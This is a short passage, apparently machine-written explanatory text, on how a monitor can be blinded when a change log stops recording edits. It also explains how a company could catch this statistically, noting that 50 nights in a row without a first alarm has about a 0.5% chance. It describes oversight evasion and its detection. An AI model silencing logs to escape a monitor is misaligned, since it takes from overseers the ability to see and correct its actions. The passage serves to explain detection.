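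The change log could also stop recording edits, and the monitor would then raise no alarms, just like the diver check. The company could detect this too from its count of first alarms. If nights are independent, the chance of 50 in a row without a first alarm is only about 0.5% at the usual rate.
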